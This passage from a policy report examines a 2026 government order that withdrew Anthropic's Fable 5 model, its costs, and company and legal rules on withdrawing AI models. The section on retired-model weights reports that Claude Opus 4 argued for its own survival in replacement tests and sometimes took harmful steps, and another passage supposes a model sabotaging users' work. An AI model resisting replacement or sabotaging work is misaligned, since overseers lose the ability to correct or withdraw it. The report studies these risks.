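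Security specialists argued that the order would harm the public too. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order, SC Media reported. More than 100 people signed it. One of them, Chris Wysopal of the software security company Veracode, told Roytburg that companies use the same models to find flaws in their own code, so removing the models hurts defenders as well as attackers. He said the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the developer and let it repair the safeguard.

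Wysopal was probably right about repair, since a new classifier eventually settled the matter. The danger to defenders is harder to establish. They still had Opus 4.8, and if weaker models could do the same work, as was argued, defenders could manage without Fable 5 for a few weeks.

### What it cost Anthropic

Anthropic had already filed confidentially for a public share sale, on 1 June, when the order came. The forecasting company FutureSearch then cut its estimate from about 88 to 78 per cent that the sale would happen by 21 May 2027. It reasoned that Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice.

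Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar orders could follow and could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned of political backlash against its views on AI safety. But companies list everything that might go wrong in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings do not show that the suspension did lasting damage. The IPO went ahead on 19 November, and the company was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day, according to the Associated Press. Investors had valued it at $965 billion shortly before the suspension.

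Revenue also kept growing. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and more than $65 billion in July, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. At May's rate, the company would have taken in about $2.4 billion in 19 days. The suspension probably cost it only a small part of that, because customers could keep paying for its other models.

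Growth slowed to about 45 per cent in the third quarter, when revenue was $16.8 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown to stronger competition, customers' dislike of several Opus models, possible seasonal effects and Fable's data rules, but does not mention the suspension. The timing supports leaving it out, since all but the last day of the suspension fell in the second quarter. However, the data rules are a drawback of the safeguards. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it admitted in June that this was unpopular with customers.

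### Foreign customers

The order was aimed at foreigners, and it showed them that the US government could cut off an American model overnight. Linthicum thought foreign customers might gradually move to models made in their own countries, although he saw no real European alternative. *Fable's Return and Fallout* similarly argues that governments now have more reason to develop their own models or find less restrictive suppliers.

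There is little evidence that customers left in June. On 18 June, while both models were still offline, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul, signed a safety agreement with South Korea's science ministry and announced deals with companies including Naver and Samsung SDS, according to Pokee AI's *America's First AI Software Export Ban Leaves Anthropic's Flagship Models Dark*. The parties had presumably negotiated most of this before the order, so it shows only that the Korean parties did not withdraw. A customer that decided in June to rely less on American AI might need a year or more to do so.

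### Export controls as a way to recall a model

The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of American export controls in this way. The Commerce Department probably relied on a 2018 export law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The law lets the department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular buyers in China, but had never used one to bar all foreigners from a product.

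The department can use this power quickly because it does not have to hold a hearing or publish its reasons, and Anthropic complied the same evening. The lack of these requirements would be a great advantage in a real emergency, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. At first, Anthropic had to work out for itself which report had caused the order.

Export controls are also badly suited to recalling a dangerous model. They apply to foreigners, so the order amounted to a full withdrawal only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. If it had been able to check, British hospitals would have lost access to Fable 5, while American criminals could have kept using it. A Just Security article predicted more private, one-off orders unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules.

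The government required a limited preview of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models before OpenAI released them more widely in July. This weakens the theory that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic. The preview was also much less disruptive than a withdrawal, because companies had not yet built their work around the models.

### If the order had come a year later

The suspension would have affected customers differently after a year of use, because they would have written prompts and agents for Fable 5, and some would have planned their staffing around jobs like Stripe's. Tursio, a software company that developed a routine for changing models, still needs a couple of weeks for each change. Even a well-prepared business might therefore have spent most of a 19-day suspension moving to another model, shortly before Fable 5 returned.

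Officials would also have faced more pressure. More than 100 security specialists objected within two days to the withdrawal of a model that had been available for three days. If it had been available for a year, the objectors would have included companies whose products had stopped working, and the government might have let Anthropic keep the model running while it trained a new classifier. That would probably have been the better decision given Amazon's finding, but it would have left a dangerous model in service if the fault had been more serious.

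However, Anthropic replaced Fable 5 so quickly that few customers would still have been using it after a year. An order against two named models would have done little damage by then, because customers could have moved to a newer Claude or to a competitor.

An order against every model with the same dangerous ability would be much harder to bear. If, as Anthropic argued in its defence, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and even Haiku 4.5 could do what Fable 5 did, a government that truly considered the ability too dangerous would have had to withdraw them as well. Businesses had built software on those models, and the customers who lost Fable 5 were relying on them as a fallback.

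## Company promises and laws on withdrawing models

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 because the US government ordered it to. Its own safety policy did not require this, and less than four months earlier it had dropped a promise to replace any deployed model it could not make safe. Like Anthropic's policy, those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind focus on the decision to release a model. European law now allows regulators to have a general-purpose model withdrawn, but no US law was designed to give regulators that power.

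### What Anthropic promised and then dropped

Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for preventing catastrophic harm from its models, in September 2023. If a deployed model proved more capable than tests had shown, Anthropic would "halt further deployment to new customers" and check whether existing uses posed a serious risk. In an emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers, and it promised to support those affected. It expected to withdraw models only rarely, because it had designed its tests to give early warning.

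The 2023 policy also came closer to setting a deadline than any later version. Anthropic promised to fix newly discovered weaknesses promptly, for example within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. If attackers needed ten days to exploit a jailbreak, the company would have five days to block it. But nobody knows in advance how long attackers will need.

By May 2025 the policy included an explicit promise of withdrawal. If a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers or using a less capable model for dangerous subjects. Among equally safe measures, it would choose the one that affected customers' experience least. If none was adequate, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the danger threshold until the safeguards were ready. The policy set no deadline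 beyond acting "promptly". Anthropic also promised exercises to prepare staff for emergencies, including ones that required restricting access.

Anthropic dropped this promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and improve the rest. Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. It promises to delay deployment only in a few situations that depend on its competitors, such as when it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research.

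Anthropic argues that one company cannot make the world safe by stopping on its own, because less careful developers would then lead development. This is a reasonable objection to pausing all development, and it also applies to withdrawing a model that helps criminals, who could switch to a competitor's. But it is much weaker when the danger comes from the model's own behavior. If a Claude model were sabotaging its users' work, withdrawing it would stop that sabotage whatever other companies did.

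The current policy does require a regular decision about deployed models. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that covers all its public models and explains whether their benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the decision. If their case depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must also approve the report. The decision may lead to a withdrawal, but this schedule is too slow for an emergency.

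Anthropic can still withdraw a model whenever it wants. In April 2026, it clarified that it could take measures such as pausing development even where the policy did not require them. The earlier promise was also voluntary, and the company removed it without anyone's permission. But a written promise gives employees and outsiders something specific to hold the company to, which matters most when keeping it would be expensive.

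### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under its first policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI could deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The company considered pausing deployment a last resort, but it planned safety drills at least once a year, partly to test how its emergency decisions would stand up to "the pressures of our business or our culture".

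The next version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), lets the company release more dangerous models if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI promises to check any reasonable evidence that a deployed model's safeguards are failing and to review those safeguards. An urgent case can go through a faster process, but OpenAI has set no time limit for it and no point at which it must withdraw the model. The company's leaders make the final decision, which the board can reverse.

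The change log also lists "Deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI explained that it was turning to continuous attacks on its own safeguards, which it considered a more durable approach. Such attacks can test whether a safeguard works, but not whether managers would agree to withdraw a popular model at short notice or whether customers' software would keep working afterward.

| Policy | If a deployed model proves dangerous | Time limit | Fallback for customers | Exercises |
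|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Stop adding customers; add safeguards for existing ones | Half the time to catastrophe, as an example for fixing weaknesses | Support, but no named substitute | Test emergency procedures |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Interim measures, then withdrawal | "Promptly" | A less capable model | Emergency exercises |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Strongly consider pausing" | None | None | None promised |
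| OpenAI, 2023 | Pause deployment only as a last resort | None, but a faster process for emergencies | None | At least yearly |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Review the safeguards | None, but a faster process for emergencies | None | Given lower priority |

OpenAI may soon change its policy again. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a security incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be dangerous enough at hacking to be rated critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework and that new monitoring added about 20 per cent to its computing needs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating, the company's first, and announced stronger safeguards for the model's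 release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what conditions might invalidate that judgement. Those conditions could be used as triggers for withdrawal, but OpenAI does not commit to doing so. It also has an incident response plan, with teams to investigate and contain problems, but the published summary gives no deadline for containment.

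Stopping a model is probably the easy part of withdrawing it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it could halt a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Research has no paying customers who need a replacement, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI would decide to withdraw ChatGPT's main model.

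Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has changed in a similar way. In the first version, from May 2024, the company planned to pause deployment or development if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. Under the September 2025 version, Google must approve a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before a general release. The company can update the argument and the safeguards afterwards, but it has not set a deadline for withdrawing a model or promised customers a substitute.

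### Keeping the weights of retired models

Anthropic has made firmer promises about models it retires. In November 2025 it committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences it expresses about future models, but did not promise to act on them.

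Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value a particular model's character, and researchers can learn from old models. Models might also have preferences or experiences that matter morally, though Anthropic is uncertain about this. The fourth reason, and the most relevant to safety, was that some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 usually argued for its survival by acceptable means, but sometimes took harmful steps when the test left it no other option.

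A model that resists replacement would be harder to withdraw, especially if it could act on its own. Keeping the weights might help by making retirement less final, but this depends on how models respond to such assurances. Anthropic offered the policy as a precaution, not a proven remedy. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement, along with a request that Anthropic give more support to users attached to particular models.

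Preserving weights also lets a company bring a model back. After retiring Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, Anthropic kept it available to paying users of its app and to developers on request. It has not promised to do this for every model, because each one it serves adds cost and complexity. A stored model is not an emergency fallback, because the company would have to find chips for it, make it work with current software and check its safeguards before customers could use it.

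The promise could also have conflicted with Anthropic's safety policy at the time. The May 2025 version committed the company to deleting a dangerous model's weights if it could not protect them from theft. Anthropic dropped that commitment too when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

### European powers to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that selects job applicants, and for general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT-5. If a provider has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. The provider must also tell the businesses that use the system. National authorities can order the same measures and set a deadline of no more than 15 working days.

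The EU postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

The rules on general-purpose models came sooner. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Article 93 of the act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

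This power concerns the model's risks, not its users' nationality as the export order used against Fable 5 did. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply, also lists withdrawal and recall among the steps to take when a model's risk is unacceptable. But the act does not require providers to keep a substitute ready. The Commission would have to weigh the danger against the disruption without any guarantee that hospitals or banks had an alternative.

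### California's vetoed shutdown rule and the laws that followed

SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 but that never became law, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models promptly and to describe in detail when they would do so. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers' models.

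The bill also required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. This was an unusually early attempt to address dependence on AI models in law, although it did not require developers to prevent the disruption. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so companies that publish weights would not have had to shut down copies that others had downloaded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings.

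The state laws that followed rely mostly on disclosure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company safety policies were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law has no procedure for ordering a model offline.

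The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, banned the deployment of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state removed the ban when it brought the act closer to California's law, leaving duties to publish and to report. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, with an annual independent audit as its main addition. An auditor may find that a company has broken its own promises, but this helps little if the company never promised to withdraw any models.

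SB 53 could make a promise to withdraw a model enforceable, because a developer must keep any such promise it includes in the framework the law requires. This also gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave the promise out. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main safety policies, which lets them change those policies more freely.

American authorities have other powers, but lawmakers designed them for different purposes. The Federal Trade Commission has obtained settlements that required companies to delete models trained on improperly collected data. In 2021, for example, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models built from its users' pictures. A court could also order a company to stop a harmful practice, but the case might take months.

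### How recalls work for cars and medicines

Older industries have more settled arrangements. The US road safety regulator can order a car recall, although manufacturers start most recalls themselves. The manufacturer must offer a free repair, a replacement or a refund, and most owners can keep driving until the repair. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can't order a recall of most medicines, but it can ask for one, and companies usually agree. The FDA also monitors supply, and makers of important medicines must warn it of interruptions and plan for risks to production. In 2019, after several manufacturers recalled the blood pressure medicine losartan because of a possible carcinogen, the FDA temporarily tolerated slightly higher levels of the impurity so that patients would not run out. Even an experienced regulator may therefore leave a faulty product in use when people depend on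 it. No comparable body monitors whether enough substitute AI models are available, and AI customers' compensation depends largely on their contracts.

### Drills, deadlines and substitutes

O'Brien and colleagues proposed most of the missing arrangements in 2023. They wanted developers to set specific thresholds for action, decide in advance who could order a withdrawal and prepare fallbacks for customers. They also suggested setting up a dedicated team, modelled on the security centres that many companies staff around the clock, and stating in customer contracts that a withdrawal is possible.

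A drill would test several of these at once. A developer could move a small share of willing customers to an older model for an hour, without telling the customers' engineers exactly when, and count what failed. It could repeat this with a competitor's model or with no model at all. Google's engineers already practise ordinary rollbacks for the same reason. Drills would cause some disruption, but customers would discover weak points while they could still return to the original model.

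Deadlines for withdrawing a model are hard to write. Anthropic has found detailed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid, and a fixed rule could force a company to withdraw a model over a harmless finding. A company might also avoid looking closely for evidence that would trigger the rule. A deadline for deciding what to do would avoid some of these problems. For example, a developer could have 24 hours after a credible warning to restrict the model or give a regulator written reasons for leaving it unchanged.

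A duty to keep a substitute would be the most expensive measure, because spare chips bring in no revenue while idle. Regulators could limit it to uses where an interruption might kill people, such as emergency services, and let customers choose between an older model, a second supplier and trained staff. Trained staff cost more, but they are the only option that would still work if the same danger appeared in every large model.
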